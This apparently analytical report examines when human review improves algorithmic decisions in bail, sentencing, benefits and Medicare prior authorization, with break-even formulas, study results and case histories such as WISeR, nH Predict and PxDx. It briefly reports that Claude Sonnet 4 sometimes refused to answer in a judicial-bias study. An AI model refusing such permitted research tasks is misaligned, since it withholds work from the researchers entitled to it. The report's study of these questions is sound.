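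If a risk score were binding, its cutoff would determine whether a 29% risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted, which is a question about values. Making the score binding would hardly change the number of people in jail in the mid-Atlantic city, because the tool recommends release for 84% of defendants and judges release 83%. In Dane County, it would increase the share of defendants facing cash bail by almost half.

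The finding that most judges do worse than chance also supports jailing fewer people, a reform that requires no algorithm. By the study's estimates, releasing everyone in the mid-Atlantic city would raise the number who get into trouble from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants. It would also free 17 in 100 who are now jailed but wouldn't get into trouble if released. People would disagree about whether to accept that trade.

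A binding score would also overrule the 10% of judges who improve on it. Letting only those judges depart from the score would be better in principle. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the difference is partly due to skill. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the good ones, and a court could hardly decide which judges may depart from the score by whether they used to be police officers.

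A more limited approach is to make the score binding only where the evidence for it is strong. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule of this kind would have commissioners follow the PSA only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. Even that rule was guaranteed to reduce wrong decisions by less than one per 200 cases. Rambachan's results are more encouraging, but they come from a simulation with a much better model.

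For bail, it seems reasonable to test giving a score more authority, at least where the law tells judges to consider only risk and the tool works well on local defendants. In a random half of cases, a court could require judges to follow the score unless they give written reasons for departing from it. None of these studies has tried this, so nobody knows whether it would stop the bad overrides or just discourage all of them. The legislature would also have to choose the cutoff openly, because in practice the cutoff determines how many people go to jail.

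The same argument fails for sentencing. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may pursue several objectives, while scores often cover only some of them, so researchers can't tell whether a judge who departs from the score has made a mistake. The Virginia judges who spared young defendants knowingly accepted a higher risk of reoffending because they thought those defendants deserved less punishment. A more accurate prediction would not prove them wrong about that. A legislature that made such a score binding would be deciding that youth should count against a defendant.

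### Language models as judges and forecasters

Language models can read a whole case file, so in theory they could use some of the information that point scores miss. Most tests so far have not given them that information. Ben-Michael and colleagues had Llama3, an open model that is now well out of date, decide the Dane County cases from the same recorded facts that the PSA uses. Its decisions were harsher than the commissioners' and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often in every group the researchers examined.

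*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tests whether a language model's general knowledge helps to predict reoffending after sentencing. That knowledge did not improve on predictions from the recorded facts alone. This is unsurprising, because the facts were already organized in columns, which left the model little to interpret. A fairer test would include interviews, letters and police reports.

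Other experiments compare how AI models and judges apply the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model's decisions followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy influenced the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up using a different case, reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while judges did so 52% of the time.

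This is strong evidence that a model can apply a legal rule more consistently than judges do. The evidence doesn't carry over easily to sentencing, because both experiments treat sympathy as legally irrelevant and count departures from the law as errors. A sentencing judge often has wide discretion within the law and may properly consider a defendant's youth, remorse or hard life. A model that ignored these factors would be consistent but would leave out part of the judge's job.

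*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for two human biases. The models showed less of a halo effect than people, meaning that one good quality had less influence on how they judged a person's other qualities. But they were more likely than people to judge victims as especially virtuous, which could matter if a model recommended harsher sentences when it judged the victim more virtuous. Results also differed between models and between runs of the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. A court that let such a model set sentences would need to fix the version and the number of runs in advance, or a defendant's sentence could depend on which run the court used.

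## When human review changes the outcome and when it does not

Judges who see a risk score and caseworkers who check an automated benefits decision correct some of the system's mistakes and add new ones. Human review makes decisions more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose a system gets a share e of cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the outputs that were correct. If every error costs the same, review reduces errors when

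c × e > f × (1 − e)

A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct outputs lowers the error rate only if the system is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, she removes 2.0 errors per 100 cases and adds 2.85, so the error rate rises to 5.85%. If it is wrong 10% of the time, she removes 4.0 and adds 2.7, so the error rate falls to 8.7%. The break-even error rate is f / (c + f), where c is the share of errors she catches and f is the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns.

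For 10,000 cases and a 5% error rate, her work would look like this.

| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the output | 9,215 | 300 |
| She overrides it | 285 | 200 |

If a case has only two possible answers, the condition is met when more than half of the overrides are right. Here only 200 of 485 (41%) are right.

A more accurate system needs a more careful reviewer. If a system errs in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors, she adds more errors than she removes once she wrongly overturns more than about one in 250 correct outputs. Staff who improved an old system's results may therefore worsen those of a more accurate replacement without changing how they work.

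Review also has to save more than it costs. In the invented benefits office from earlier, an average error costs $4,200, and review and delay cost $50 a case. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, this reviewer prevents a net 1.3 errors per 100 cases. That saves $5,460, while reviewing the 100 cases costs $5,000. The system error rate at which review breaks even rises from 7% to about 9.7%.

Review can also be worthwhile when it increases the number of errors, if the new errors do less harm than the ones it prevents. Suppose the system errs in 5% of cases, always by wrongly refusing a claim at a cost of $5,000, while the reviewer's errors are all wrongful payments that cost $1,000. Per 100 cases, she prevents two wrongful refusals, saving $10,000, and adds an average of 2.85 wrongful payments, costing $2,850. After the $5,000 for review and delay, the net gain is $2,150.

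### What changes the reviewer's two rates

Automation bias lowers c. A reviewer may act on a wrong output, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion, which is distrust of automated outputs even when they are more accurate, raises f. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of guidance for organisations, notes that aversion often arises when algorithms decide things about people, such as who gets a visa.

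Reviewers need time because finding an error usually means reading the file, while accepting an output takes one click. The Dutch regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. It cites research on social-media moderators who typically had a few seconds for each post. The researcher concluded that the moderators made the process look human-controlled, though they had very little control.

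A reviewer who has information the system lacks can catch errors that careful reading alone would not reveal. The regulator's example is that an algorithm might misread a blank address field when the person lives at a protected address. Sometimes the reviewer has to contact the person to find this out. If she can't, or if her screen shows only a score and the data behind it, she can do little more than repeat the system's work.

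Expertise helps reviewers, but they can lose it by reviewing instead of doing the work themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply an old finding about automation to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. The more the system does, the less practice its supervisor gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Their proposed remedies include deliberate pauses in the software, staff rotation and work that keeps skills up. They argue from other people's studies and do not test these remedies.

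Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so the group's c was effectively zero.

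### Who gets the blame

Reviewers also think about who will be held responsible for a mistake. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied this in Kentucky, where court officers could tell judges a defendant's risk level over the phone. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The state still calculated risk the same way, so a judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

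In Albright's model, a judge takes the blame if someone she releases gets into trouble, but nobody can check whether a defendant she jailed would have done so. Suppose a release that goes wrong brings her 10 units of blame and there is a 20% chance of this, so she expects 2 units from releasing the defendant. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which she considers as bad as 3 units of blame. That averages out to 1.5, which is less than 2, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation to release him halves the blame, the expected blame from release falls to 1 and she releases him, even though her estimate of the risk is the same.

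After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had not used the risk levels until the law required it. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff, who had rarely received them.

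The results fit the explanation about blame, though judges may also have been deferring to the legislature's stated wishes. Either way, a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's prediction. A reviewer who feels safer following the AI's output will overturn fewer correct outputs, but she will also catch fewer wrong ones.

Reviewers can face especially strong blame for overriding a harsh output with a more lenient decision. Albright describes calls to remove the Milwaukee district attorney after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls were partly a response to the mismatch between the bail and the man's risk assessment. If an agency investigates only the overrides that go wrong, its staff have a good reason to stop overriding.

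### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A more accurate system might make its reviewer less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He asked them to consider only the applicants' mathematical ability, which he could check because the applications came from an international survey that had tested their skills. He gave the recruiters AI of different quality, or none, and told them how accurate it was. They practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

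| AI's accuracy | Outputs the recruiter followed | Recruiter's accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that people with good AI "fall asleep at the wheel" and that a firm may do better with a worse system. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application, which supports the first claim. But the difference in accuracy, 74% versus 75%, could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a finer scale that included the recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was borderline statistically significant.

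Recruiters who used the better AI scored 74%, but they would have scored about 85% if they had accepted every output. They overrode about a quarter of its outputs, and the figures imply that only about three in ten of those overrides were right. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its outputs. Most of the accuracy the recruiters lost came from trusting the AI too little, although Dell'Acqua's title suggests that they trusted it too much.

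### Experiments on people and AI together

The recruiters' results are fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its 370 comparisons use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

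People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone. The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between set options.

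People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks, with AI that was right 73% of the time.

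| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

We can use the formula for review to estimate how differently people used advice of the same quality. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have wrongly overturned at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

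These experiments mostly predate modern generative AI, but a newer analysis has found the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies of generative AI and extracted the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

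Both analyses set a demanding standard because they pick the winner of each experiment, people or software, after the results are in, whereas an agency has to choose before it knows which will do better. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. Still, the 2024 split between strong and weak AI suggests that if an agency keeps giving a person the last word on every case as its software improves, that review becomes more likely to reduce accuracy.

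The 2024 analysis found that explaining the AI's answer made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task looked better than having a person approve a finished answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found a significant association between dividing the work and better results, but experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

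### Over-reliance in experiments and overrides at work

In many laboratory studies, people accept wrong advice. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

At work, though, professionals often reject what the system recommends. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city departed from their tool's recommendation in 18% of cases, and Colorado's adjudicators changed most of the AI's drafts. In Kentucky, judges still required money bail in roughly 54% of the cases where the law recommended against it, and they only had to give the court officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

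These findings are compatible. Experimenters usually know the right answer, so they can count how many wrong outputs people accept. Workplace records show how often officials override a system but seldom whether they were right to. Suppose a system gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong and officials override 1,800 of its outputs. If only 300 of those overrides correct an error, the officials look independent but still let 700 errors through.

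Participants in an experiment often know only what is on the screen and have little reason to care about the result, whereas a judge may have heard from a defence lawyer, have aims that the score leaves out, and worry about the next election. Staff seem more likely to defer to an output when they handle many similar files and the output looks like a fact, such as a debt, rather than an opinion about risk.

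The EDPS calls a risk tool at Durham Constabulary in England a classic case of automation bias because officers often followed it, but they may have done so because they agreed with it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments nevertheless rely heavily on human review. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

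Ben Green, a public-policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that relying on human oversight can make things worse. He surveyed 41 policies, some of which restrict decisions made only by a machine, some of which stress that officials keep their discretion, and others of which require "meaningful" human input. All rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that the evidence mostly contradicts it. People miss the algorithm's errors, and some of their overrides introduce new ones.

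His second objection, which follows from the first, is that if a rule treats human review as a safeguard, an agency can use a system that would be too inaccurate or controversial to run alone by adding a reviewer. The reviewer catches few of the errors, but the public and the courts think someone is checking. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the output, although she had little control over it.

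Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight the agency proposes, and then to get public approval before using the system.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, written for two American advocacy groups, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that people should be involved in individual decisions about public benefits, with enough time, training and power to overturn an algorithm's output. They also want benefit recipients to have a say in how agencies choose and design these systems. They agree that oversight can't fix every problem and that the first question is whether to use an algorithm at all.

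They acknowledge that research offers few concrete answers about which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices. They also assert that human oversight improves outcomes, but they cite Green's paper, which mostly argues the opposite. Their proposals may well be sensible, but an agency that followed them would still have to check whether its reviewers were helping.

A stronger reply comes from a case Green himself discusses. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff screening child abuse reports used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the family, which probably helped. Sztandar-Sztanderska similarly argues in *How Context Matters* that research has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected how working conditions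 affect caseworkers' ability to oversee automated systems.

Reviewers can also find faults in the system itself, a benefit the formula leaves out. A caseworker who notices the same odd debt in ten files may have found a fault that affects thousands of people. Reporting it would help far more people than correcting the ten files, but only if managers act on the report. Officials warned about both Robodebt and MiDAS, and the systems kept running.

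These replies show that Green's first claim is too broad, because some people do catch errors, but they do not weaken his case for demanding evidence. Reviewers' ability to improve on a system varies so much between workplaces that a rule requiring "human oversight" guarantees very little unless someone measures the result.

### How to test the reviewers

An agency can measure c by mixing files with known wrong outputs into the ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 40 of 100, c is about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. The agency also needs to include files with outputs it knows are right, or it will reward reviewers who reject everything. It should use old or fictional files so that no claimant gets a wrong decision because of the test.

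The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers will catch a monthly income of $90,000 much more easily than wages the system assigned to the wrong month. Too many planted errors would also make staff more suspicious than usual, and the agency would overestimate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day.

Another test is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the output. The Dutch regulator suggests comparing these decisions with the algorithm's. If senior staff then work out the right answers, the agency learns whether its reviewers are better or worse than the system. In the 2024 analysis, this was the best predictor of success. If reviewers then see the output and are allowed to change their decisions, the agency also learns whether they abandon correct answers. Testing only a random few per cent of cases limits the extra work.

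When an algorithm chooses whom to investigate, the regulator also suggests adding randomly selected people the algorithm did not choose. Reviewers then cannot assume that everyone they review is suspicious, and the agency can check whether they treat the two groups differently when the facts are similar.

Audits of past decisions are cheaper, but they must cover accepted outputs as well as overrides. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, a sample of 100 overrides would include about 41 that were right, which shows that review is adding errors. A sample of 500 accepted outputs would include about 16 missed errors. The two samples give a rough estimate of c and f. The auditors should not see what the system or the reviewer decided, because either could influence them.

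Review times can show that a reviewer approved a file without reading it, for example if she took 15 seconds to approve one that takes four minutes to read. A long review is much weaker evidence that she read the file, since she may have left it open while doing something else. Dell'Acqua recorded clicks as well as time, and found that recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application but did not open significantly more of it.

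An agency should avoid setting a target for overrides, even if the current number looks suspiciously low. Staff can meet a target most quickly by overturning outputs in close cases, whether or not they have found anything wrong.

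## Systems that may approve but may not refuse

Careful review takes time, so an agency may want to save it for the decisions where a mistake does the most harm. A system that can approve cases but not refuse them saves it for refusals. New Zealand's automatic benefit renewals fit this pattern, and several American states now require something similar of health insurers. This makes sense when wrongly refusing someone does far more harm than wrongly paying them. How well it protects people depends on whether a person really decides the refusals and on how long everyone waits for an answer.

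### How unequal costs produce two cut-offs

Suppose a system estimates the probability p that a claim is ineligible. The loss is A for a wrong approval, D for a wrong refusal, and r for referring the case to a person who settles it correctly.

| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Approve automatically | p × A |
| Refuse automatically | (1 − p) × D |
| Refer to a person | r |

Automatic approval has a lower expected cost than referral when p × A < r, so the system should approve when p is below r/A. Automatic refusal has a lower expected cost than referral when (1 − p) × D < r, so the system should refuse only when p is above 1 − r/D. If a wrong approval costs $500 (A), a wrong refusal $10,000 (D) and a referral $50 (r), the system should approve when p is below 0.10 and refuse only when it is above 0.995. A claim that is 97% likely to be ineligible should still go to a person, because refusing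 it has an expected cost of $300 and referring it costs $50.

Banning automatic refusals altogether costs little more. The ban only affects claims that score above 0.995, and it costs at most $50 per claim. If 1,000 claims a year score that high, the ban costs the agency less than $50,000. If the scores are overconfident and 50 of those 1,000 claimants are eligible, automatically refusing all 1,000 claims would do $500,000 of harm.

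Reviewers' mistakes change the two cut-offs by very different amounts. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of eligible claims and wrongly approves 10% of ineligible ones. A referral then costs $50 + (1 − p) × $200 + p × $50. The cut-off for automatic approval rises from 0.10 to about 0.38, because a referral now exposes eligible people to a wrongful refusal. The cut-off for automatic refusal only falls from 0.995 to about 0.99. With these costs, reviewers' mistakes justify approving more claims automatically but give little reason to refuse more.

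### Why a 99.5% cut-off is hard to validate

Before a system refuses claims by itself, the agency should know that fewer than one in 200 of those refusals would be wrong. By the rule of three, that takes about 600 high-scoring claims, none of them eligible. Checking an approval cut-off of 0.10 takes only about 30 claims without an error.

Even a good system will often fail the stricter test. If one in 400 of its refusals is wrong, which is half the permitted rate, it has about a 22% chance (0.9975⁶⁰⁰) of making 600 refusals in a row without a mistake. If the agency finds one mistake, it needs about 950 claims to reach the same confidence.

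Someone also has to know the right answer for every claim in the sample. If senior staff mislabel 1% of files, about 6 in 600 correct refusals will look wrong, so the agency can't tell whether the system meets the standard. Appeals don't solve this, because people who never appeal may also have been eligible. The system can also do well across the 600 claims overall and still usually be wrong about a small group, such as people with a rare illness.

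### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient has it. Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and some disabled people, rarely required it until January 2026. That month, the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began requiring it for some treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction.

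The pilot covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It excludes emergencies. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), about 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of these treatments in 2024.

In each state, one private vendor uses AI to compare requests with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. If the vendor does not approve a request, a licensed clinician must confirm that it fails the criteria. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor may also treat the patient without asking first, but DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

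Cohere Health, the vendor for Texas, describes its technology as "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", in a Medscape report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. This description closely matches one-sided automation, but outsiders know little about the software itself.

CMS also planned to exempt doctors, starting in July, if it had authorised at least 90% of their requests. This matches the 0.10 cut-off in the example, but the right cut-off depends on the price of the treatment. In 2024, Medicare paid an average of $21,200 for a skin-substitute treatment. At that price, a $50 review is worthwhile if the chance that the request is ineligible exceeds about 0.2%. Medicare has since cut the price by about 90%, which raises the cut-off to roughly 2%, still far below 10%.

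### What a vendor earns from a refusal

CMS pays vendors a share of the spending they prevent. That share is 10% to 20%, according to a hospital group's letter cited by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. Nerve-stimulator treatments cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, so a vendor could earn roughly $1,700 to $3,400 before adjustments for refusing one and nothing for approving it.

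CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other rules discourage wrongful refusals. A vendor gets no payment if the doctor later wins on resubmission or appeal. It gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, but bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a vendor's pay or remove it from the pilot.

These rules make it unprofitable to refuse a patient whose doctor will keep contesting the refusal, but they do much less to protect a patient whose doctor gives up. Suppose a refusal is worth $2,000 to the vendor and 40% of doctors drop the request. Wrongly refusing an eligible patient then earns the vendor an average of $800, minus the cost of handling the other doctors' resubmissions. The patient may lose $10,000, but the vendor's D is close to zero.

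Appeals are also a weak check. According to DLA Piper, a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim, so someone has to risk an unpaid bill to find out whether the refusal was wrong. Low quality scores reduce a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10%, according to government records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Medicare has had trouble with similar incentives before. DLA Piper says earlier auditors who worked for contingency fees caused so many refusals that a large backlog of appeals built up.

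### Approvals, delays and treatments that never happened

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Cohere told the Texas Medical Association that it approves most online requests in real time, so most of the initial approvals were probably automatic.

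If so, the first step left 38 of every 100 requests unapproved, and physicians then approved 22 of those, so they clearly weren't just rejecting whatever the software flagged. The figures don't show whether the other 16 requests were ineligible. Private Medicare plans approved more than 92% of requests at least partly in 2024, but those plans require authorization for a much wider range of treatments. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* also cautions that the Texas figures cover one state for a short period.

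In Washington, by contrast, the vendor Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to about 1,000 pages of records that EFF published in September after suing CMS in March 2026. Two vendors together refused over 20,000 requests. Local coverage rules and a different mix of requests may explain part of the gap with Texas, but CMS itself asked Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

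Vendors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. Figures from the University of Washington's medical system, published by the Office of Senator Cantwell, show that urgent approvals went from taking one day to taking 15 to 20 days. CMS eventually ordered Virtix to submit a plan for fixing its delays, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026).

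Even after getting an authorization, some doctors in Arizona were not paid, because Medicare also required a tracking number that often arrived days later. An automatic approval is useful only if the office that pays the bill treats it as binding.

Approval rates also leave out patients whose doctors never requested approval. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a comparison of the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap narrowed after March. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful or necessary.

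CMS officials defend the pilot as a way to stop paying for inappropriate care. According to PYMNTS, they expected some difference from private Medicare plans at the start, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn the documentation rules. The vendors largely blamed the delays on a rushed start. That explanation is plausible for the first months, and the records don't show that the AI caused the delays. But CMS chose the launch date despite warnings from doctors and a vendor.

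Hanson reports that the pilot was still running in November 2026. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the vendors. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but Congress passed a stopgap law that keeps it running until December 11, 2026. The next spending bill could still end the pilot, which CMS has scheduled to last through 2031.

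### State laws on refusals by insurers

Some states' insurance laws allow automated approvals but restrict automated refusals. Since January 2025, California has let only a doctor or another qualified professional deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Since September 2025, Texas has banned insurers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska also restrict refusals by AI alone.

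If a law requires only that a doctor make the decision, an insurer may be able to argue that a signature is enough. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and forbids relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Even this rule is hard to enforce unless the insurer records what the director looked at and for how long. State insurance laws also generally do not govern Medicare plans or employers that insure their own staff.

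### nH Predict and PxDx

Two disputes over insurers' software show how a person can formally issue a refusal that software has largely decided. nH Predict estimates how long someone will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital, based on similar past patients. In 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and Humana, alleging that the insurers used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

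The news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. If so, the prediction was at least a presumptive output, whatever the company called it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the patients pursue their claim that the company had broken its contract. Its policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

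The patients' lawyers put the tool's error rate at 90%, because appeals reversed about nine in ten of the refusals that patients challenged. That figure doesn't measure the error rate for all refusals, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and they may well have had unusually strong cases. But with so few appeals, the insurer could not claim that the other refusals were correct just because nobody had challenged them.

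Cigna's PxDx is a much simpler program that checks whether a test or procedure matches the diagnosis on the bill. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, all the reviews would take about 100 hours. Cigna replied that PxDx is not AI, that it covers mostly cheap tests, and that patients have already received the care when a claim is refused. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the program to proceed.

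Cigna's reply is relevant to the size of D, since an unexpected bill usually does less harm than a missed operation, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to count as a review. Because r is the cost of a referral that settles the case correctly, an insurer that spends only a few cents on a signature has in effect chosen automatic refusal. If it counted those few cents as r, its refusal cut-off would look stricter than it is.

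### Delay and unchecked approvals

A system that may not refuse can still leave people waiting for an answer. Suppose review costs $50 and each day of waiting costs the patient $20. If review takes three days, a referral costs $110 and the system should approve automatically when p is below 0.22. If the wait grows to 20 days, a referral costs $450 and the cut-off rises to 0.90. A long backlog is therefore a strong reason to approve more requests automatically.

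An agency could use the same arithmetic to defend automatic refusals, because the refusal cut-off falls to 0.955. A better response is to hire more reviewers, or to treat a request as approved if nobody answers it by the deadline. The second option would also give a vendor that earns money from refusals a reason to answer quickly. In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer told CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Approving every request was the safer way to fail, but Innovaccer's online portal opened late, and many patients still waited for weeks.

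Nobody appeals against an automatic approval, so mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose an agency approves 60,000 claims a year automatically and 3% are ineligible. The mistakes cost $900,000, much less than the $3 million it would cost to review every claim. If dishonest applicants then learn what gets through and the ineligible share rises to 12%, the mistakes cost $3.6 million. Having staff check a random 1,000 approvals would cost $50,000 and easily reveal the change. Mixing those files into ordinary work would also keep reviewers from assuming that every claim they see is suspicious.

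Medicare's spending on skin substitutes shows the risk of approving claims by default. KFF reports that this spending rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and that federal inspectors found unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not control, so better screening would have prevented only part of it.

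### When approval harms someone else

One-sided automation is based on the assumption that a wrong approval mainly wastes money, but some wrong approvals hurt people, for example when an agency lets a dangerous person foster children. Suppose that mistake does $500,000 of harm and the other costs stay the same. If reviewers are always right, the system should approve automatically only when p is below 0.0001, so a person must review almost every application. The refusal cut-off stays at 0.995, because A does not appear in that formula.

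This result is very different if reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly approve 10% of unsuitable applicants and make no other mistakes, automatic refusal has a lower expected loss than referral whenever p is above about 0.17. Few people would want software to refuse applicants who are 83% likely to be suitable. The agency should instead spend far more than $50 on each review, because halving the reviewers' mistakes would be worth thousands of dollars per high-risk application.

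Approving one person can also hurt another when the budget is fixed. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for humanitarian aid that ranks households in a queue for human review but never rejects anyone. Nowak has not yet trained it on real data. If there is money for 10,000 households, the household ranked 10,001st gets nothing, even if nobody formally refuses it. The person in charge would need to check households on both sides of the cutoff, because moving one family up pushes another down.

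## Medical software, from advice to autonomous decisions

A wrongly renewed prescription can injure the patient, whereas a wrongly approved benefit claim mostly wastes money. Medicine therefore has fewer approvals that are safe to automate, and most medical software only advises clinicians. American law encourages advisory software by exempting some kinds of it from regulation as a medical device. But software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease has given results without a doctor since 2018, and Utah now lets AI companies work towards issuing prescriptions on their own.

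### Four criteria for exempt advice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, explains that such software must meet all four of these criteria:

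- It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

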